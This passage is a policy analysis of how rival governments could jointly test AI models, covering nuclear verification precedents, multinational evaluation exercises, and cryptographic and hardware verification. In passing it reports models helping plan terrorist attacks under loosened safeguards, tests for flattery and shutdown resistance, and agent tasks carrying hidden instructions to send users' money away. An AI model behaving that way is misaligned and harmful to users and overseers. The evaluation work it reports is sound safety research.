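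The experiment helped end the deadlock over the treaty. The two governments agreed on detailed rules for measuring tests, and the US Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990. In February 1990, the Bush administration had stopped alleging "likely" violations in its report to Congress and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. It did not admit that the accusations had been wrong. Relations were improving anyway, so the experiment does not deserve all the credit.

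Van der Vink and Paine argue that some American officials had promoted CORRTEX to delay a complete ban on nuclear tests. The method needs a cable in place before the explosion, so it cannot detect a secret test. Both had an interest in the dispute, since van der Vink worked for a seismology consortium and Paine for an environmental group that had set up seismic stations in Kazakhstan. But they quote a former Pentagon official who wrote in 1988 that opponents of a ban saw CORRTEX's limitations as "virtues". The Soviet Union had given the United States the yields of five past tests as well as the Semipalatinsk explosion. The US government refused to publish the yields, even though Moscow had reportedly agreed to their release, so outside scientists could not use them to check the accusations.

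*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites the experiment as a precedent and suggests that research on verifying AI agreements may be suitable for cooperation. American and Chinese testers could copy the experiment's basic design by testing the same model side by side, each with their own methods, and comparing results before either government relied on them. They could start with a model whose weights are public. However, two competent teams can get different scores from the same AI model without either being wrong, because one gave it different tools or more time. When the two teams' yield figures differed in the experiment, at least one had to be off, because an explosion has only one true yield.

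### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

Secrecy is a harder problem for warhead inspectors, who need to know whether an object is a real warhead even though its owner cannot let them see the design. One solution is an information barrier, which is equipment or a procedure that measures something secret and reveals only an answer in an agreed form, such as a green light for yes and a red light for no.

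From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on this kind of inspection in the Trilateral Initiative. Glaser, Barak and Goldston note in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012) that the initiative checked only that an item contained plutonium, in at least a minimum mass and with a mix of isotopes within set limits. Because the owner knew these thresholds, it also knew exactly what kind of fake would pass. The owner also had to be sure that the equipment's electronics leaked no secrets, while the inspector had to be sure that the owner had not tampered with them.

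The three researchers proposed a different approach, which they developed further in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without giving them any other information. The inspector compares an object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A neutron beam hits the object, and detectors behind it count the neutrons that get through. These counts would reveal the design, so the owner secretly preloads each detector with enough counts to bring the expected total to an agreed number.

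Here is an illustration with three detectors and an agreed total of 1,000:

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count through a real warhead (secret) | 700 | 450 | 620 |
| Loaded beforehand (secret) | 300 | 550 | 380 |
| Total for a real warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total for a fake that lets 650 through at detector 2 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 |

If the object is genuine, the inspector sees a neutron count of about 1,000 everywhere, the number both sides agreed on in advance. Neutron counts vary at random, so a total of 1,000 typically varies by about 32, the square root of 1,000. A reading of 1,200 is far too high to be chance. The loaded counts must vary at random in the same way, because otherwise the scatter in the totals could reveal something about the warhead.

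The owner might try to cheat by loading detector 2 with 350 to match the fake. To prevent this, the owner prepares a set of detectors for each object, and the inspector randomly assigns the sets to the objects. If the fake gets the real warhead's set, detector 2 reads 1,200 for the fake and 800 for the real warhead. With one fake and one reference warhead, the owner has a 50% chance of escaping detection in each round, but only about a 3% chance over five rounds.

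In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tried the idea with metal cubes in place of a warhead. They used seven detectors containing tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons strike them, which avoided electronics that either side could rig. The agreed total was 1,191 bubbles. The matching object passed, and three of the four fakes clearly failed. The fourth had aluminium in place of one steel cube. A genuine object would produce a result as unusual as this fake's about 1.3% of the time, so the researchers recommended repeating the test or using a stricter standard.

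In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, point out that the method only shows that objects match. Without a trusted reference warhead, a set of identical empty containers would pass. Even a slightly misaligned warhead could fail the test, and a failure reveals part of what the owner loaded into the detectors. Repeating the test makes cheating harder, but each measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours.

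A joint AI test could use the inspector's late random choice by drawing tasks at random from a large pool after a developer had submitted a model and could no longer change it. The developer then could not prepare for those particular tasks. The comparison itself would be less useful because it can show that two objects are the same, but not how capable a model is, which rivals also want to know. Similar cryptographic methods might still confirm that a company had submitted the model it actually uses.

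## Who could run joint tests of AI models, and what have joint tests found so far?

In 1988, nuclear scientists measured the same explosion with two sets of instruments. Government testers have since done something similar with AI models, but only among partners. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. China has never been a member and took no part in the network's three joint exercises. No later joint test that included China has become public.

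In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members were mostly trying to find out whether different institutes get the same result when they test the same model. American and Chinese testers would face the same problem with much less goodwill between them.

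### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from the American company Meta. They used easy public tests to compare procedures, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024).

One test, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Even so, the American institute measured a score of 96.4% and Singapore's measured 89.9%. The teams exchanged code and output logs and read the model's answers together. They found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different rules for extracting the final answer from the text. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

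The institutes also got different scores on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer:

| Institute | Instructions to the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |
| Singapore | Basic, with four examples | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | Basic, with no examples | 73.3 |

The institutes had deliberately written their prompts differently to see how much it mattered, and they reported a range of scores for different prompts. Prompts will not shift every test by the same amount, but a nine-point spread is large, given that only about 12 points separated GLM-5.2 from Claude Opus 4.8 when CAISI tested them on fixing software bugs.

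The mathematics discrepancy is more encouraging. The three safety institutes explained the gap between their results within weeks because they were willing to show each other their code and logs. In the Vienna talks on troop cuts, the two alliances never explained the gap between their counts, partly because the East kept the details secret.

### Ten languages and an automated judge

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025. The members tested Mistral Large, from a French company, and Google's Gemma 2. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that they translated most of a set of about 700 English prompts into nine other languages, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Some prompts were requests for help with violent crime, tax evasion or piracy, and others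 were attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions.

Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The report does not identify which model received which score. Both models were usually a little safer in English than in other languages.

The network also tested whether a language model could do the grading, since human reviewers are slow and expensive. The automated judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. In the most common kind of disagreement, the judge approved an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. For example, one prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of another person's hair. The model advised consulting a lawyer but also explained what the test required, and the judge passed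 the answer while the human reviewer failed it.

Human reviewers also had trouble agreeing. The Canadian team, which reviewed the answers in Cantonese, pointed out a problem with a prompt meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so there was nothing wrong with helping there. American and Chinese reviewers would probably find many more prompts like this. A capability test can avoid most such arguments by using tasks with a checkable result, such as an attack on a piece of software, which either works or fails.

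Members also tested Mistral Large on hacking tasks. This time they agreed on prompts and used the same software from the start, which made the results quicker to review, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The United States contributed to the analysis.

### Testing agents

The third exercise, in 2025, covered agents, which are models that plan and use software tools to complete a task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from every member except the United States, although the testers used an American version of one of the benchmarks.

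Singapore led one half, on fraud and leaks of private information. Each agent got 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and banking. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, for instance a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. Two models acted as agents and two more as judges:

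| Model | What the figure measures | Average | Range across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (larger, closed) | Tasks the agent passed | 46% | 33–57% |
| B (smaller, open) | Tasks the agent passed | 23% | 14–35% |
| C (large, closed) | Verdicts that differed from a human's | 23% | 15–36% |
| D (smaller, open) | Verdicts that differed from a human's | 28% | 23–41% |

The averages for the two judges come from the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. The judges were usually more lenient than the human reviewers, though both were stricter in Mandarin. If an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask the user a question, humans failed it for having started, while some judges passed it because it had not finished the task. Two governments that used different automated judges could therefore get different results from identical answers.

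The pass rates are hard to interpret for two other reasons. With 156 tasks, a score of 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so small differences between languages mean little. An agent could also fail because it used a tool badly. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. A low score could therefore mean that a model was dangerous or that it was incompetent, and a rival government would very much want to know which.

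Britain led the other half, on hacking, which is closer to what a joint assessment of capability would need. British, European and Australian testers gave two open models 40 professional-level security puzzles from a benchmark called Cybench and 79 easier ones from Intercode. Each model had ten attempts at every puzzle. The testers then changed one setting at a time to see which ones affected the score:

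- The choice of benchmark mattered most. Both models did far worse on Cybench.
- Changing the prompt or removing one of the tools had no significant effect.
- Doubling the amount of text that a model could read and write, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), produced almost no extra successes. One model used up its allowance on 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but it wasted the extra text too.
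- Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's score.

The model that was sensitive to temperature is Model E in the full report but Model F in the British institute's summary. This mistake does no harm among partners, but a similar one in a joint American and Chinese report could start a dispute.

The number of attempts also matters. On Intercode, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. If a model has probability *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

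1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds on 20% of its attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so one government could truthfully report 20% and another 89% for the same model. The lower figure describes how reliable the model is, but the higher one may be more relevant to hacking, because an attacker can often keep trying until something works.

Bugs in the test environment may also have lowered the scores. The models ran into bugs on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, although those tasks were still solvable.

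### What the members have agreed

In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement, which appear in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed that testers should:

- decide what a test is for before running it
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its normal performance, and set up the test accordingly
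- check the results for faults, for example by reading transcripts
- report each test separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- state the uncertainty and make tests realistic
- consider different languages and cultures

The ten governments left five questions open. They had not settled whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, what testers should do first when money and time are short, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a complete AI system, which includes the tools and safeguards around a model. They also had not decided how much testers should share when openness might help someone reproduce a dangerous ability. Rivals would find that last question the hardest, and even these friendly governments have not answered it.

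The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and published their first guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Its most useful advice is that testers comparing models should always score answers by the same criteria but need not give every model the same prompt. To find out the most each model can do, they should look for the prompt that suits it best and record every change they make. This approach would suit a joint assessment well, since each developer could set up its own model and both sides could use a common marking scheme.

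However, the guide doesn't cover agents or how to interpret results, the two things a rival would care most about. The network plans to work on agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### American and British tests before release

The network's exercises mostly used models that anyone could download, but in late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested two American models that were not yet public: an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The companies gave the institutes access for a limited period and saw the findings before releasing the models.

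The institutes ran what NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls "separate but complementary tests". Each compared the new model with several older ones. The American institute used 40 public hacking challenges. The British one used 47, most of them private, and published results for those at what it called apprentice level. These are the success rates, with the figures for o1 taken from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*:

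| Hacking test | New model | Best older model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, American test | 32.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, British test | 36% | 29% |
| o1, American test | 45% | 35% |
| o1, British test | 36% | 46% |

The American and British institutes got opposite results for both models. In the American test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly worse at hacking than the best older model, and o1 was better. In the British test, Claude was better and o1 was worse. Both institutes warned that small differences might be within the margin of error, and the American gap for Claude was one task out of 40. Still, the results differed even though the institutes belong to close allies, have skilled staff and tested the same models at about the same time. If American and Chinese testers had got such results, each side would probably have accused the other of rigging them.

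The version of o1 they tested also had trouble using tools. The testers adapted their software to help it recover from errors, and warned that a better-adjusted version might score higher.

Some results stayed secret even though the testers were allies. Both institutes tested the models' knowledge of biology, which could help someone make a weapon, but the British institute did not publish its findings.

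UK AISI and CAISI worked together again in July 2026 to test China's Kimi K3. In that test, they also scored GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench. CAISI had scored it at 21.4% on its own a few weeks earlier, so the results were at least roughly repeatable. The models' Chinese developers were not partners in the test.

British access to American models has proved less secure than it looked in 2024. Early in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute, and *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported British fears that only Washington would review frontier models in future. Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the British institute until US authorities had tested them, according to press reports summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI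 models* (Kelly, 2026). By 11 October Washington had reversed course and the companies could again give Britain early access, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

The closest thing to a test between rivals involved two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, which each ran their own safety tests on the other's models in June and early July 2025. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*. All of these models were already public, but the companies tested them with some safeguards loosened. Both published their results on 27 August.

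The testers looked for bad behaviour, such as flattering users, helping with crimes or resisting being shut down. With looser safeguards, some models helped plan terrorist attacks. VentureBeat reported that models that reason at length before answering generally held up better against attempts to get round their rules, and that OpenAI's o3 came out as better aligned than Anthropic's Claude, which roughly means that it behaved more as its developers intend.

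Anthropic explained that there are far too many possible test scenarios for one research team to explore. A rival's testers will try things that a model's developers have not thought of, and they have no reason to be lenient. The companies also published on the same day, so neither had to face bad publicity alone.

The exercise shows that competitors can examine each other's models from outside and publish unflattering results about their own. But OpenAI and Anthropic work under the same laws, each could already buy access to the other's public models, and they did not try to measure whose models were more capable. The United States and China would be testing for abilities that their armed forces might use, and would have no common court to turn to if one side broke the terms.

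### Possible testers

A joint tester would need access to the models, the skill to get the best out of them and enough independence for its results to be credible. Both governments would also have to accept it. None of the obvious candidates meets all these conditions:

| Tester | Access | Skill | Independence | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Some unreleased American models; Chinese models with public weights | High | Part of the US government | Very low in Beijing |
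| UK AI Security Institute | As CAISI, but Washington can interrupt it | High | Government of a close US ally | Good in Washington, low in Beijing |
| CnAISDA | Best placed to get Chinese models; only public versions of American ones | Depends on its member institutes | Linked to the Chinese state | Very low in Washington |
| Singapore's institute | Mostly public models | Strong on languages and joint testing | Government with good relations with both | Best of the six |
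| A UN body | None yet | None yet | Answers to many states | Better in Beijing than in Washington |
| METR | Whatever developers allow | High, especially on agents | Private, but American | Doubtful in Beijing |

CAISI's link to American intelligence is a problem in addition to its location. Experts from the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, helped the American institute test o1's hacking abilities. Their expertise probably improved the tests, but a Chinese company would have good reason not to give an unreleased model to people who work with that agency. The delegations to the 1988 nuclear experiment also included intelligence agents, so the presence of such agents need not rule out cooperation when both sides are watching.

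China's AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) was launched in Paris in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. It could represent China in talks with those institutes, but the testing would have to be done by its member organisations, which include Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported that the Chinese authorities had also begun work on an official benchmark for problems such as data leaks and false answers, neither of which is a good measure of how advanced a model is.

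China prefers to work through the United Nations. In July 2026 one of its diplomats in Geneva said China supported AI governance within the UN framework because all countries could take part equally, according to Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency's work on warhead inspections shows that an international body can take on sensitive technical tasks. But the agency had decades of experience with nuclear material, and a UN body for AI would have to compete with the leading companies for testers. The Trump administration has also opposed giving international bodies control over AI.

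METR, a non-profit organisation in California, measures how well AI agents complete long tasks on their own. The network's guide refers readers to METR's protocol for agent tests, so governments already take its methods seriously. METR is independent of the companies whose models it tests but needs their permission to see unreleased models. The Chinese government might also doubt that an American organisation could refuse if the US government demanded its results.

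Singapore is the most promising candidate. Its AI Safety Institute led the language tests and half of the agent tests, so it has practice getting several governments to use the same procedures. It can also bring Chinese and other researchers together. The institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which followed a scientific meeting in May, lists people from Huawei, Fudan University and Zhejiang University alongside one from Japan's safety institute. But researchers can attend a meeting without their governments agreeing to anything. Singapore also has less experience than Britain or the United States in testing unreleased models for dangerous abilities.

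Neutrality may also become harder. China founded the World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2026, and it had 38 members a month later. The US government was then drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps, according to *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). A country that both governments trust today could lose the trust of one by siding with the other.

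The two governments may not need a single tester whom both trust completely. Singapore could provide the computers and the marking scheme while an American team and a Chinese team each tested the same models. Each team could submit its scores before seeing the other's, to guard against either adjusting its figures. The teams could then look for the cause of any difference, as the institutes did in the 2024 pilot. Singapore would need to be able to keep secrets, but it would not need to be the best tester. It would still need permission to test the closed models, and in September 2026 the White House was reluctant to give that permission even to Britain.

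## What could be exchanged without revealing how a model works or what it makes possible?

A joint test, in Singapore or anywhere else, would put four kinds of secret at risk:

- the model's weights, because anyone who copies them has the model
- the training methods, which could help a rival build a similar model
- the level of a dangerous ability such as hacking, which a rival could take into account when planning an attack or a defence
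- the test questions, which show what the testers know and what they fear

The developer has to keep the weights, methods and ability level secret from the testers, who have to keep their questions secret from the developer.

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a brief from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes two ways in which talks between American and Chinese experts could do harm. One is proliferation, which means spreading information about how to build more capable AI, for example by leaking weights or training methods. The other is "unintended capabilities disclosure", which means revealing, against a government's wishes, how good its country's offensive or dual-use (civilian and military) AI is.

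Guest and Williams give three reasons why a government might not want a rival to know its AI capabilities. If a country is known to be strong in cyber defence, rivals may invest in better attacks or compete in some other way. If a country reveals that the AI running its infrastructure is fragile, rivals know where to strike. And a rival that is more certain of what a country can do may act more boldly.

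A government that is behind may feel safer if its rival is unsure how far behind it is, and joint assessment is meant to reduce that uncertainty. However, the disclosure would be deliberate, and Guest and Williams accept that governments sometimes have good reasons to share such information. The practical problem is to stop the rival from learning more than the two sides agreed to share. Participants could reveal more by accident while discussing their research priorities, or on purpose because they think it will build trust. Engineers who spend weeks comparing code to find out why two scores differ would have many opportunities to do either.

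Bucknall and colleagues consider joint work on evaluations riskier than joint research on verification, which means confirming a claim someone has already made. An evaluation may uncover something about the model nobody knew, whereas the parties can limit verification to facts they have already agreed to share. This difference favours START's approach of declaring first and checking afterwards.

### A hypothetical AI data memorandum

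As an illustration, suppose the United States and China exchanged a memorandum every six months with one entry for each country's most capable model. It might have eight fields:

| Field | Sample entry | What a rival learns | What else it could work out | Coarser version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier and status | Model 14, unreleased | Which model the entry describes | How many models the country has trained, if the numbers run in order | Random code |
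| Date training ended | 9 March | How recent the model is | How long developers hold models back | First quarter |
| Training compute | 3 × 10²⁶ operations | How large the training run was | How many chips the developer has and how efficiently it uses them | 10²⁶–10²⁷ |
| Agreed test scores | 1,260 points overall, plus a score for each test | How capable the model is | Its weak spots | 1,200–1,400 overall |
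| Test conditions | Prompts, tools and number of attempts | Whether scores are comparable | The developer's elicitation methods | "Standard" or "developer's best" |
| Danger thresholds | Hacking: crossed; biology: not crossed | Whether the model has an ability that both sides consider dangerous | Which attacks the country could or could not carry out | "At least one crossed" |
| Incidents | Two, with full descriptions | What has gone wrong | Flaws that an attacker could use | Number and type, after repair |
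| Pace of progress | 1.9 times the earlier rate | How soon the entry will be out of date | How far the developer has automated its own research | "Slower", "similar" or "faster" |

Two harmless-looking fields can give away a secret when a rival combines them. Suppose an American and a Chinese model get the same score. If the American developer used C₁ operations to train its model and the Chinese developer used C₂, the ratio

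E = C₂ / C₁

is a rough measure of how much more efficient the American training methods are. With C₁ = 3 × 10²⁶ and C₂ = 9 × 10²⁶, E is 3. China would not learn what the American methods were, but it would know that they could cut its computing costs by two-thirds, and might try harder to steal them. If both countries reported only that they had used between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations, E could be anything from 0.1 to 10.

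Bands protect a secret less well when the exchange repeats. If a country reports 10²⁶–10²⁷ operations in January and 10²⁷–10²⁸ in July, a rival can tell that the country's largest training run passed 10²⁷ between the two reports. The governments would therefore have to consider what a whole series of memoranda would reveal.

Coarser test scores also make the capability gap harder to measure. CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, a lead equal to a little over eight months of American progress, at about 55 points a month. If both countries reported scores in 200-point bands, the American model would be listed at 1,200–1,400 and the Chinese one at 800–1,000. The gap could then be anywhere from 200 to 600 points, or roughly four to eleven months. Bands of 100 points would narrow that range to between five and a half and nine months.

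Published estimates of the gap already range from about two to eight months, so 200-point bands would add almost nothing to what both sides know about released models. The bands would be more useful for unreleased models, since neither country has test results for the other's.

The test conditions are sensitive because a good way of testing a model can also be a good way of improving it. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and is now part of the standing instructions of some reasoning models. A developer might therefore accept common limits on time, tools and attempts but refuse to show its prompts. A rival then could not tell whether a surprising score came from a better model or a better prompt.

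A yes-or-no answer about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold works like the green or red light of a warhead information barrier, but with AI either answer can be sensitive. A "yes" for hacking is a warning to a rival about what the country could do, while a "no" may reassure the rival or encourage it. The country could hide which ability its model has by reporting only that the model has crossed at least one threshold, but the rival might then prepare for all of them.

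Incident reports are easier to share safely, because a flaw is most useful to an attacker before the developer fixes it. A country could report the incident promptly and describe the flaw only once it is fixed. The two governments could also keep the whole memorandum from the public, although this would not protect them from each other.

### Who sees the questions?

The memorandum does not include the test questions, but the governments would have to agree on them. A test of whether a model could attack a country's infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which Bucknall and colleagues note a rival would learn by taking part. They add that a good test of a dangerous ability could also help a malicious developer measure progress towards it. They suggest that rivals start with less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content.

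Guest and Williams suggest discussing how to test for abilities that would help an AI system escape human oversight. The American and Chinese governments both have an interest in detecting these abilities. Either subject would give their testers practice in working together but reveal little about the capability gap.

To test hacking ability, testers could use browser flaws that are already public, as ExploitBench does, or simulated company networks that resemble no real one. These tasks would reveal little about either country's defences. However, a model's training data may include descriptions of the public flaws, so a high score could partly reflect memorization. New tasks avoid this problem only until a developer sees them. Whether the developer sees them depends on where the test takes place.

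### Remote access

The simplest way to protect the weights is to leave the model on its developer's computers, as with any closed model. The testers send their tasks over the internet and score the answers.

METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic gave METR access for ten business days and let it read the model's reasoning as well as its answers. Anthropic also provided a large declaration, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR relied mainly on this declaration and checked a few parts of it with a small number of tests, including one of open-ended research. METR drafted the summary of its findings, but Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final version. Two rival governments would probably need a stricter rule about who controls the wording.

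Remote access is cheap, and testers already use it routinely. For the memorandum, it could help check the test scores and danger thresholds, but not the date, the training compute or the incidents. However, the developer can record every question, so the testers can't safely reuse them. The testers also can't be sure which model is answering.

A developer would also worry that the testers might train a model on its model's answers, as Anthropic has accused Moonshot of doing. A joint test would produce far fewer answers than the millions Anthropic alleged. The British-led hacking exercise, for instance, had 1,190 attempts per model. But records that include the model's full reasoning are more useful to a rival than ordinary answers. The developer could hide the reasoning or return only a pass or fail, but the testers would then lose the logs they need to explain a strange result.

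### A sealed computer

A sealed computing environment is a machine that both sides have inspected and that neither can look into while it is running. A test might go like this:

1. American and Chinese engineers examine the computer and the testing software, then disconnect it from every network.
2. The developer loads the weights in encrypted form, and the testers load their questions in encrypted form.
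3. The machine decrypts both internally, runs the test and scores the answers.
4. It prints the result in the agreed format, such as "1,200–1,400".
5. Both sides watch as staff destroy the machine's drives and memory.

This would protect the weights from the testers and the questions from the developer, which remote access can't do. The computer need not be enormous. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion weights running on eight Nvidia H100 chips, which fit in a single server. The largest frontier models probably need more chips, but a government could easily afford them. Most of the cost would come from inspecting the equipment, guarding it and flying engineers out to watch it.

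The method is less mature than remote access. Bucknall and colleagues wrote in 2025 that early proofs of concept suggested secure test environments could keep test data private. Keeping a frontier model's weights safe from a foreign intelligence service is much harder, because the weights are worth far more than the test data and the service might have years to prepare. Each side would also suspect the other of tampering with the machine. Bucknall and colleagues warn that privileged access for a joint test could let someone compromise the testing system or the model.

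A sealed machine also limits what testers can measure. It can't connect to the live internet, so an agent that normally searches the web has to work with a saved copy. If the machine crashes or produces an odd score, nobody can look inside to find out why. The American and Singaporean institutes needed each other's logs to explain their different mathematics scores. With a sealed machine, they would have had to find the cause beforehand, in a trial run on a public model. American and Chinese testers could run a similar trial on an open model such as GLM-5.3 before either government submitted a secret one.

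### Signatures from a chip

Hardware attestation is a way to show which model produced a score. It relies on a chip with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. When the developer loads a model, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the weights, a short number that changes if any weight does. The chip then runs the test and uses the key to sign a statement that the model with this fingerprint, running this software, produced this result. Only someone with the secret key can produce the signature, which anyone can check using the manufacturer's matching public key.

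In the memorandum, the fingerprint could serve as the model's identifier. If the developer later used the same model elsewhere, it could show that the fingerprint matched. The fingerprint would not reveal the weights, but nor would it prove that the model was the country's best, so a state that submitted a weaker model would pass this check.

A chip can calculate a fingerprint and a signature very quickly, so each test would cost almost nothing extra. Making chips that both countries trust would be expensive. The United States designs most of the chips used for frontier AI, and China might suspect that a built-in key came with a hidden way to control or spy on the machine. A chip's owner can also open it in a laboratory, and an owner who extracted the key could sign any score.

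Bucknall and colleagues call the development of such hardware methods "nascent" and say they must withstand physical tampering. Designing them together could help each side trust the result, but each might need detailed knowledge of the other's chips, and either could hide a backdoor that let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Some proposed devices would work whatever the design of the AI chip, so neither side would have to explain its chips to the other.

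The United States has shared security technology with a rival before. Bucknall and colleagues note that in the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapon. A modern AI chip is much more complex, with billions of components, which is a good reason to use a small separate device if engineers can make one work.

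### Mathematical proofs

A cryptographic proof could show which model produced an answer without anyone having to trust a chip. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic, with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, released a prototype called FlashProve. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, the same idea Glaser, Barak and Goldston applied to warheads. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), the method could be useful for consumer products and internal security, and might help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

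In a joint test, the developer would first publish a commitment, a file that ties the developer to one particular set of weights without revealing them. The testers would then send a question, and the model would reply. The developer would produce a proof that the committed model generated that reply, and the testers would check the proof on their own computers. If the developer had secretly used another model, it could not in practice produce a proof that passed.

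Pogorelec reports these figures for Llama 4 Maverick, a public model from Meta:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once per model |
| Making a proof | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | About 19 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds |
| Extra chip time compared with running the model normally | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

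A company with millions of customers could not afford to multiply its computing costs by 72, but a joint assessment might happen only twice a year. At 110 tokens a second, proving 1,000 answers of 1,024 tokens each would take one chip about two and a half hours. Proofs for agents would take far longer. If all 1,190 attempts in the hacking exercise used their full allowance of 2.5 million tokens, proving every step would take one chip about 313 days, or 100 chips about three days. The real time could be much longer, because frontier models may be larger than Llama 4 Maverick and proofs for long texts may be slower, but the expense would still be small for a government.

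The testers could also ask for proofs of only some of the answers, chosen at random after the developer had submitted them all. Suppose a developer replaced 5% of the answers with ones from a stronger model. If the testers demanded proofs of 100 randomly chosen answers, they would have a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of catching at least one replacement. New START's missile inspections relied on the same principle, with a much smaller sample.

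FlashProve is not ready for this use. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling it "intermediate progress". The system exists as a paper, a formal protocol and working code, and Pogorelec notes that Anthropic does not promise that all three match. The researchers used Lean, a computer proof assistant, to prove that the protocol has the right security properties. They also wrote a slow reference checker in Lean, and the everyday checker agreed with it on every test proof. But people still have to inspect the Lean statements by hand, and nobody has formally verified the program that makes the proofs. Chinese cryptographers could do this work themselves because the code is public, so they would depend less on American assurances than they would with an American chip.

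The method also exposes the questions to the developer, who has to run them through the model and still sees every answer before the testers do. A combination might work better, in which the test runs in a sealed computer and a proof or signed fingerprint identifies the model. The governments would then need both technologies to work, and neither has yet had to withstand an attack by a rival state.

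### METR's redacted assessment

None of these methods would help much with the memorandum's last field, the pace of progress, because a developer's internal records are the best evidence of how fast it is progressing and why. An attempt to assess this at Anthropic shows how hard it is to share the result convincingly.

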